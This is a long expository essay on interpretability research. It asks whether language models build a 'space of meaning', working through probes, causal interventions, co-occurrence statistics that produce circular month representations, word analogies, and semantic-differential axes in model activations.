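# Measuring the space of meaning inside a language model

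## What the claim says, and what would count as evidence

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The model is trained on a single task, next-token prediction. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers a little to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation.

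A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers locate a point in a space, much as two coordinates locate a place on a map, but the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together, which has encouraged a popular account of language models. According to this account, a model gradually builds a space of meaning during training, understands that space, and generates text from within it.

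The account runs together four claims that can fail separately:

- The space has dimensions that carry meaning, so that moving a point one way corresponds to, say, a change from male to female.
- The space forms gradually in training.
- The model uses the space when it generates text.
- The space is the model's own, and having it amounts to understanding.

A hand-made table of which words occur near each other in a newspaper archive could have meaningful dimensions, but nobody would say the table writes or understands anything. A model's dimensions could also be real even if they appeared all at once. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and describing that evidence requires some vocabulary.

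### From token to point

Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up whenever the token occurs. The word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a loan as in a sentence about a river. Differences between the two uses arise in the model's layers, a series of processing steps. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a token in its context is called an activation. After some layers, the activations for the two uses of "bank" can be far apart.

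A layer adds to the list it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the layers so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In a toy model with two coordinates, a token might start at (1, 0), receive (1, 1) from the first layer and (1, 0) from the second, and end up at (3, 1).

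A language model therefore has many representation spaces, one for its embeddings and one for the activations at each layer. A finding about one space may not hold in another. The spaces also change during training, so testing whether one formed gradually means repeating the same measurement at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save as training proceeds.

At the top of the stack the model turns the last activation, h, into probabilities. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector u_y. The model multiplies h and u_y coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives the dot product h·u_y, and then sets

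P(y | text) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ_v exp(h·u_v),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose h is (3, 1) and the vocabulary holds just two tokens, with output vectors (2, 2) and (−1, 3). The dot products are 8 and 0, and the first token gets a probability above 99.9%.

This formula settles a small part of the claim about use in advance, because the program is built so that the position of the final point determines the prediction. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that theory based on the formula covers only the last layer. Researchers still have to test whether a particular direction they have identified and named, often many layers earlier, has any effect on the output.

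### Angles and directions

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The three vectors from the toy example are a = (3, 1), b = (2, 2) and c = (−1, 3). For a and b, the dot product is 8 and the lengths are √10 and √8, so the cosine is 8/√80, or about 0.89, and the two point in nearly the same direction. For a and c, the dot product is 0, so the cosine is 0 and they are at a right angle. Doubling a to (6, 2) would change neither cosine, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. The model's output formula does depend on length, and halving h to (1.5, 0.5) cuts the first token's probability to about 98%, so cosine similarity can miss something that affects the prediction.

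A second common tool is principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, in order of variance. For a, b and c, the first principal component is (0.91, −0.42) and accounts for about 99% of the variance. It describes how the points spread out, which may have nothing to do with meaning.

That first component mixes the two original coordinates, and a "dimension of meaning" is usually a mixture too. Researchers mostly find that a property such as gender or size corresponds to a direction across many of the thousand numbers in the list, rather than to a single number. A point's value on that direction is a weighted sum of all its coordinates. Suppose that some property lay along the direction (1, 1), so that a point's score was the sum of its two coordinates. Then a and b would both score 4 and c would score 2. But a and b agree on neither coordinate,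 so someone who inspected the coordinates one at a time would miss the match.

Barez and colleagues explain that in the middle of an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so single coordinates there can mean something. In the residual stream, no operation singles out any coordinate. One could rotate the whole space, together with the parts of the model that read from it and write to it, without changing the computation. Even in the MLPs, single units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to people. One explanation is that models represent more features (properties of the input) than they have coordinates, by giving the features directions that are almost perpendicular. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, since units with mixed responses can also arise when there are enough coordinates for every feature.

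A dimension can also be curved. Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, all features are straight directions. Lee and colleagues dispute this by listing studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. Under the weak form, at least some features are straight directions. They object that nothing could refute this form, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the test data. Naming the feature matters because "gender" has meant different things in this literature. In one study it meant turning "king" into "queen", and in another it meant the bias in sentences that begin with a question to a nurse. The test data matter as much. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, got 75% on one set of analogies of the form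 "a is to b as c is to what?" and less than 30% on a larger set.

### The distributional hypothesis

The standard explanation for why numbers fitted to text would carry meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which is that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists proposed it in the 1950s.

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements the word occurs with, each in its position. He proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, as one collects more sentences, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" keep appearing in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contain both words or depend on the professional title. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some environments, but "lawyer" does not fit sentences about who examines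 someone's eyes. Harris thought that the amount of difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the amount of difference in environments, so one could measure closeness of meaning by counting environments. He did not think the match was exact, and he noted that Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to him, doubted that anyone could establish such correlates of meaning.

*A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (Firth, 1957) contains the often-quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth's example was "ass", which habitually occurs with "you silly". Likewise, "cows" occurs with "milk" and "milking", but "tigresses" does not. Firth treated these habitual combinations as one of several levels of meaning. Another was the situation in which people speak, including who takes part, what they do, which objects are around them and what effect the words have. A model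 trained only on text gets a huge amount of data about which words occur together, but information about the situation only where someone wrote it down.

Harris also distinguished between structure in a language and structure in its speakers, and the distinction applies almost unchanged to language models. He held that distributional structure exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. Whether it also exists in the speakers is a separate question of fact, which the analysis of texts does not settle. For example, a linguist could have stated how words in -ic relate to words in -ity before logicians coined "analyticity". This would not have shown that speakers already had the pattern in their heads, since the habit may have developed only when somebody needed the new word. Harris wanted outside evidence, such as association tests or new coinages.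 Similarly, finding a regularity in the training text does not show that a model has learned it, but researchers can examine the model's internals directly, which Harris could not do with speakers.

### Presence, arrangement and use

Researchers may find that information about a property is present in a model's activations, that it is arranged there in a certain way, or that the model uses it. Even specialists have confused these three findings. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace the distinction to neuroscience, where researchers had to learn to separate what a group of cells represents from how the information is organised and from what information other cells use. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts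 how people categorise.

To show presence, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen property from the activations. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable. Lee and colleagues define a layer with activations h as representing a property linearly if there are weights W and an offset b such that Wh + b predicts the property within a stated average error on the test data. Presence is necessary for the claim about dimensions, but it does not show that the model uses the property, because the definition does not involve the rest of the model.

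High accuracy can also be easy to get. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) includes a test of whether activations at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, can be used to tell if a prompt contains a navigation task or a Boolean logic task. Directions chosen at random gave the right answer 82.5% of the time on average, because the two tasks differ so much in their wording. A probe that scored 80% on this test would have found nothing special, even though guessing would score only 50%. Every such figure needs a chance baseline, which is the score the measure gives when there is nothing to find, and 50% is often the wrong baseline.

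Calling a property a "dimension" means that its values lie in some order along a line or a curve. An experiment with the board game Othello, which Lee and colleagues recount, shows that a model can contain information about a property without arranging it in this way. Researchers trained a model on records of moves and then probed it for what stood on each square. Linear probes scored 62–75% when they had to tell black stones from white, but 99% when they had to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model therefore did contain the stones' colours, which can be worked out from who owns each stone and whose turn it is. But the player to move is black on one turn and white on the next, so a single straight direction for "mine" picks out black stones now and white stones a move later, and a linear probe cannot make that switch. The low score resulted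 from the choice of question, but could easily be mistaken for evidence of missing information or a curved representation.

Use is the hardest of the three to show because researchers have to intervene, changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as it should. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) does this in a case small enough to check completely. The team trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. In the string ([{}]), the number of open brackets runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Probes could read this depth from the activations, along with the distance between brackets, but removing the directions the probes had found hardly changed the predictions. When the team blocked the one attention link from a closing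 bracket to its partner, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

In further tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. The result therefore shows only that removing them from the residual stream leaves the predictions intact, not that the model ignores depth and distance. The models are also tiny, and the task rewards looking up a single token, which may make this kind of outcome more likely. Still, anyone who relied on the probes alone would have described the wrong mechanism.

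A weak probe is also poor evidence that the model doesn't use the information. In the Qwen3-VL-8B test, intervening on one direction had an effect about 38 standard deviations above that of random directions of the same size, yet that direction told the two tasks apart only 54% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the positions of the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, a swap could flip the answer even where probes recovered little.

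Testing the claim about gradual formation requires the same kinds of evidence, collected over time. A property may be decodable well before the model uses it. The choice of measure also affects how gradual the change looks. Barez and colleagues note that the share of exactly right answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

The remaining claim is that the space is the model's own and amounts to understanding. "Its own" could mean that the structure is in the model and does not come from the probe or the test set, which good baselines and interventions can support. It could also mean that the model itself shapes how it organises meaning, beyond what any system would learn from the same text. Testing this second meaning requires comparison with other models and with people. It also raises a difficulty for nearly every method that starts from a human word, since,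 as Barez and colleagues allow, a model may have concepts that no human vocabulary names. Whether the space amounts to understanding is a separate dispute, in which people disagree about what understanding requires. Some require contact with the things that words refer to, which no measurement of angles between activations could establish.

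## How the statistics of text give words a geometry

Harris thought one could measure how close words are in meaning by counting the environments they share. Word-embedding methods do something very similar, and the counts contain enough structure to place the months on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this happens.

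### From counts to vectors

P_ij is the share of nearby word pairs in a corpus that consist of words i and j, and P_i is the share of word i alone. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. They treated words at most 16 positions apart as nearby and gave closer pairs more weight.

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, since "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate one would expect if the words were independent:

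PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ).

A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. If they occur together twice as often, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. If they never do, it is minus infinity, which is awkward for any method that has to fit the values. Karkada and colleagues therefore use a close relative of PMI,

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

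which always lies between −2 and 2. A pair at twice the chance rate gets 0.67, nearly the same as its PMI, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2. The two measures drift apart for strong associations. At ten times the chance rate, PMI is 2.30 and M* is 1.64.

M* is a table with 25,000 rows and 25,000 columns. To compress it, one looks for its eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern φ, with one number for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table, so that M*φ = λφ. The number λ is the eigenvalue, and the modes with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring signs) account for most of what is in the table. If one keeps the d strongest modes, word i gets the coordinate

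w_iμ = φ_iμ √|λ_μ|

on mode μ. As long as no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of two words' vectors then matches their entry in M* as closely as d numbers per word allow.

Embeddings approximate this formula even when nobody calculates eigenmodes. Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, adjusts the vectors so that words that occur together in a corpus point in similar directions and unrelated words do not. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with connecting the resulting geometry to PMI. Karkada and colleagues rely on a more exact result from 2025, that training word2vec is approximately the same as minimising the squared difference between the vectors' dot products and M*. The principal components of the embeddings therefore closely approximate the strongest modes of a table of counts.

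### Why the months form a circle

Finding the modes of M* generally requires a computer, but for some groups of words the table is regular enough to solve by hand. For example, January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. If the co-occurrence of any two months depends only on the interval between them, moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their entry in the table unchanged. This property is called translation symmetry.

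Four seasons are enough to show the consequence. Take the made-up values 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for adjacent seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0). The winter row, for example, gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the spring row gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The result is 1.4 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenmode with eigenvalue 1.4. Shifting it by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which has the same eigenvalue because shifting every season by one leaves the table unchanged. The other two modes are the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.0, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue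 0.2.

Centring the vectors (subtracting their average) removes the constant mode. With each pattern scaled to length 1, the embedding formula puts winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). These are the corners of a square, in calendar order. The weak alternating mode adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle. The months form a similar saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle", after the crisp.

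The two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4 are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, and the argument carries over to twelve months. Multiplying by a table with translation symmetry replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the months' values, using the same weights all the way round the year. This can stretch or shrink a wave but cannot change its frequency, so the waves are the modes. A sine is a shifted cosine and has the same eigenvalue, so the two together trace a circle. Month number m gets the coordinates

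√(1/6) · [√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …].

In real text, the slow waves that form the circle have the largest eigenvalues because co-occurrence falls off as the interval grows. Symmetry alone would not guarantee this. If adjacent seasons had the value −0.4 and opposite ones 0.2, the alternating mode would have an eigenvalue of 2.0 and the circular pair only 0.8, so the first principal component would group winter with summer. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the months well, except for the entries of each month with itself. They argue that this exception is harmless because adding a constant along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue equally and so preserves their order.

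In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. They replaced each entry in the table of months with the average for its interval, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variance in the original entries. They then compared each month's predicted position with its actual position on the first four principal components. The average cosine was 0.96, compared with a chance baseline of 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

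Their theory also covers other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, transposing two major or minor chords together, or applying an inversion that swaps major and minor, roughly preserves how often they occur near each other. Storan and colleagues used this to derive an arrangement of the 24 chords that includes the circle of fifths, and it matched embeddings made from the chorales with an average cosine of 0.98. The argument therefore does not depend on anything specific to calendars or language.

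### Years and maps

Historical years also occur together more often when they are close, but they do not wrap around, so the waves have to fit a line with two ends and their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The slowest wave rises from the earliest years to the latest, and the next slowest has one sign in the middle and the opposite sign at both ends. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open horseshoe. Faster waves add bends, called ripples, that become visible in more than two dimensions.

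In Karkada and colleagues' embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, the curve has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences depend on more than the interval between years. The prediction fails where this assumption fails, which is some evidence that it succeeds elsewhere because the assumption holds there.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and could predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures. They called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". If the components are waves, a linear probe can still recover a quantity like latitude, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight slope. Karkada and colleagues prove that, if slow waves are strongest, there is a probe whose squared error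 falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of principal components it uses. Halving the squared error on a map therefore takes about four times as many components.

For a test on geography, the team assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them. This assumption gives a theoretical table of co-occurrences, whose strongest modes vary slowly across the map. The leading components of the Wikipedia embeddings do too, as do those of the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. This is weaker evidence than the result for the months, because the team made the comparison and chose the table's two parameters by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest component because it mainly reflected whether a state's name took two tokens.

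To test how much of the map in Llama-2 could come from co-occurrence alone, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors, using the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released. The probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had reached 0.88–0.91 for places. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered the items poorly.

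Part of the remaining gap arose because averaged word vectors cannot separate two towns with the same name, such as Springfield. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Recovering a map with a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything beyond word associations. Louwerse and Zwaan had already recovered the relative locations of cities in 2009 with latent semantic analysis, an earlier method that also works from counts.

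### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

One might expect the circle to disappear if the corpus no longer contained any information about which months occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested this. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together; in the procedure itself, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value, so that all 144 entries for the months in M* became 0. They then made new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the entries that the team had deleted. (They left "May" out when calculating the principal components, because of its other meanings.)

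If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the altered table in full, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they can reproduce only the strongest modes, which depend on far more words than just the months. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August".

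The theory treats the time of year, t, as a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody records but that affects many words at once. Each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is largest at the peak and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

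where K depends only on the gap between their peaks. Translation symmetry, which the earlier argument had to assume, now follows from the fact that words have seasons. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Overwriting 144 entries is a change of fixed size, so it matters less and less as the seasonal vocabulary grows.

In a smaller version of the test, the team used a table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the entries for pairs of months set to 0. This was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The team had picked seasonal words strongly associated with particular months, which favoured recovery. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

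These results make it hard to trace a dimension to particular sentences. Deleting every text that lists the months would not stop a model from learning their order.

### Word analogies

The best-known regularity in word embeddings is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", so the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* using discrete latent variables, such as royal or not royal and female or male.

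In their model, each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by its own factor, independently of the other attributes. In the simplest case, two words of the same gender occur together 1 + s times as often as chance would predict, and two words of different gender 1 − s times as often. Because PMI is a logarithm, it turns the product of these factors into a sum with one term for each attribute. The embedding then gets one coordinate for each attribute. With a for royalty and b for gender, "king" is (a, −b), "man" is (−a, −b), "woman" is (−a, b) and "queen" is (a, b). The sum works out exactly:

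(a, −b) − (−a, −b) + (−a, b) = (a, b).

Without the logarithm, exact parallelograms appear only under much narrower conditions. Korchinski and colleagues found that the logarithmic version did better than the raw ratios on a standard set of 19,544 analogies, using embeddings made from Wikipedia counts. Analogies also survive the kind of deletion tested on the months, since accuracy on a relation hardly dropped when the team removed the co-occurrences of all word pairs that exemplify it.

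Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, had already derived the parallelograms from PMI, with explicit terms for the error. The newer model also explains how many dimensions an analogy needs and why it survives deletions. It is still a great simplification, because words such as "bank" have several meanings and some attributes only make sense within others, as "breed" does within "dog". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies of nouns.

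### From word embeddings to language models

All the proofs so far concern word embeddings. Whether the results carry over to the activations of a language model is an empirical question.

Researchers first noticed the circles of days and months in language models. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) credits the finding to Engels and colleagues (2025), who also found the years of the 20th century in a U-shape. Karkada and colleagues compared their formulas with the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found the predicted shapes for both months and years. Even for word embeddings, the theory usually gets the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves right but not their absolute strengths, because the real M* has about as many negative eigenvalues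 as positive ones and the fitted version assumes that it has no negative ones.

Some departures come from how a language model processes text. Gemma reads a year digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations, which co-occurrence would not predict. When the prompt is only the word "May", its activation lies off the circle in every layer. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer, a correction that a fixed embedding could not make.

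Researchers have suggested two reasons why a theory of word embeddings should also work for transformers. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones and may build on them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that a transformer's attention, averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither proves that a deep model must end up with these shapes.

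Storan and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, building on other researchers' reports that stars and other celestial objects lie on a sphere in language models' activations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The first set, which varies most slowly across the sky, produces the plain sphere. In five of the seven models they reanalysed, the components followed the predicted sequence through the first three sets.

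However, a model can rearrange the same words for different purposes. Tiblias and colleagues gave three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters short texts in which three people did something on different dates. They scored candidate shapes by fitting a projection of the activations to each one and measuring the error on held-out examples. When the prompt ended with a question about who came first, a circle fitted the dates best in all three models. When the question was about who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best. The scores were often close, so the team used significance tests to choose between shapes. A fixed table of co-occurrences may explain the arrangement that a model starts from, but it can't explain why the arrangement changes with the question.

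### Circles that serve no calculation

A model could use a circle of months for calendar arithmetic, for example by going halfway round from August to find the month six months later. But the circle can form even when it isn't used this way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same circle in a network that never does calendar arithmetic.

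Researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia, and the network compressed this list into 1,000 numbers. With more words than dimensions, the words' directions cannot all be perpendicular, a situation called superposition. Because the directions overlap, each word that is present slightly affects the reconstruction of others.

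Prieto and colleagues show that this leakage, usually treated as noise, can help when words are correlated. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a leak from one makes the other more likely to come out right, so the network can save space by giving them similar directions. Each month correlates most with its neighbours in the calendar, and the most efficient arrangement of the twelve directions is a circle. As the team gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

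Finding a circle of months is not enough to refute the idea that features are straight directions rather than curves. A linear decoder could still recover which individual months were present, with an R² of 0.98. Each month was an ordinary straight feature, and the circle described only how the twelve directions lay relative to each other.

In other networks, the answers do depend on these shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict in which direction one US city lies from another, for example north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data had no correlations between cities to learn from. The network still developed a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the team kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed just those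 directions, which is about the accuracy of guessing among four quadrants. The two kinds of structure can look the same in a plot, so telling them apart requires checking whether correlations in the data could explain the shape and whether the network's answers depend on it.

The evidence on whether a full language model uses its circle of months seems mixed. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August". The model represents the months in a circle where it reads them, but it finds the answer with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, not by going round the circle. Its late layers then convert the sum back into a circular arrangement. Engels and colleagues reported causal evidence that models use their circles, so the circle may matter for reading in the question or producing the answer, even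 though the addition doesn't use it.

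## Dimensions named by pairs of opposites

Researchers can check a model's circle of months against a calendar and its map of states against an atlas. No such reference exists for kindness or softness, so they compare the model's arrangement of words with people's ratings. These ratings usually come from a method that psychologists developed in the 1950s.

### The semantic differential

In a semantic differential survey, people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or beautiful–ugly. Ratings on different scales are related. When people rate a word as soft, they also tend to rate it as kind, and when they rate a word as strong, they tend to rate it as big. If two scales always received the same ratings, one number would be enough for both, so fewer dimensions can summarise related scales.

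Charles Osgood and his co-authors described the method in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). They and later researchers found that ratings on dozens of scales reduce largely to three dimensions: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive). The same three appeared in many countries, which led some to suggest they are universal.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They compared the models with a recent American survey of 1,750 people, which reused 360 words and 20 scales from a 1958 study and added newer scales. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale.

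### Building an axis

For each scale, the team chose ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–awful. They subtracted the embedding of one word in each pair from that of the other, scaled the difference to length 1, and averaged the ten results:

axis = (1/10) Σ_j (p_j − n_j) / |p_j − n_j|,

where p_j and n_j are the embeddings of the two words in pair j. The result is a semantic axis, a direction from one pole to the other.

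Averaging matters because two antonyms also differ in ways unrelated to the scale. Suppose that "kind" minus "cruel" is (2, 1) and "gentle" minus "harsh" is (2, −1). The second coordinate might reflect how common the words are. The average points along (1, 0), the direction the pairs share. A word's score on the axis is its cosine with that direction, so a word at (3, 1) scores 0.95 and a word at (−1, 3) scores −0.32.

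Researchers can then correlate the scores with the human ratings, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. They can also compare the axes with each other. If people who rate something soft also tend to rate it kind, the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes might point in similar directions.

### Three components in the embeddings

Kozlowski and colleagues kept 301 words and 28 scales after dropping unsuitable scales and words that took more than one token. In the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, the scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, so an axis accounts for between about 9% and about half of the variation in the ratings. The correlations were similar but somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

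The first three principal components of the scores accounted for 40–55% of their variance. If the 28 scores were uncorrelated and varied equally, any three components would account for 10.7%. That baseline is too low for judging whether the axes themselves are related, because scores on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on one line, so a single component captures all their variance even though the coordinate axes are perpendicular.

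Comparing the axes directly avoids this problem. In the 12B model, many pairs of axes had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, while many others were nearly perpendicular. Across pairs, the cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey correlations between the same scales. This is better evidence than the share of variance because it shows which axes are close, not just how much they overlap in total.

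The first component was clearly Evaluation in both the survey and the models, with bad–good contributing most in the models. The second component matched less well. In the Gemma models it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", with blank–colorful and bland–savory contributing most. Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy" rather than Potency. The third component roughly resembled Activity.

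Naming components takes some judgement even for the human data. The scales that contributed most to the survey's second component were passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests Activity. The team still read it as Potency because its extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other.

### The same axes in the middle layers

Embeddings are fixed, so these results don't show whether the structure persists once a model starts processing text. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the comparison with activations from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They put each word into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. They again built each axis from ten antonym pairs, but this time they didn't scale the differences.

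With all 360 words and 32 scales, the weakest correlation with human ratings was above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8. The small model did slightly better than the large one. The team chose layers where preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure, so other layers may match human ratings less well.

The first three principal components of the raw axes, computed without projecting any words onto them, explained over 45% of the variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model, compared with 9.4% if the axes were perpendicular. Analyzing the axes directly avoids the problem with correlated scores, but perpendicular axes are still an easy baseline to beat. Axes built from randomly paired words would be a fairer comparison, because they would also overlap somewhat, since a model's word vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others.

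The model's first component corresponded closely to the human dimension of Evaluation, but its second and third matched the human ones less well. The match looked much better under canonical correlation analysis, which rotates two sets of dimensions to find the combinations that agree best. The model's three dimensions therefore span roughly the same space as the human three, but may differ in order of strength. Because the method searches for the best match, it finds some agreement even between unrelated data.

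### Moving a word along an axis

Both papers tested whether these angles affect what a model does. Kozlowski and colleagues asked the Gemma models questions such as whether they associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They then shifted the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored its original length and asked again. The shift also made "kind" more likely. This side effect increased with the cosine between the two axes, and averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

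Kozlowski and Boutyline made the same change in the middle layers, a form of steering. They changed the activations only where the rated word appeared in the prompt, so the shift could affect the answer only through the model's later processing. Spillover again followed the cosine. It was much smaller in the 70B model, but the effect on the scale they were steering was also smaller, by a factor of about ten. They therefore attribute the smaller spillover to the large model being harder to steer, not to its axes being more independent.

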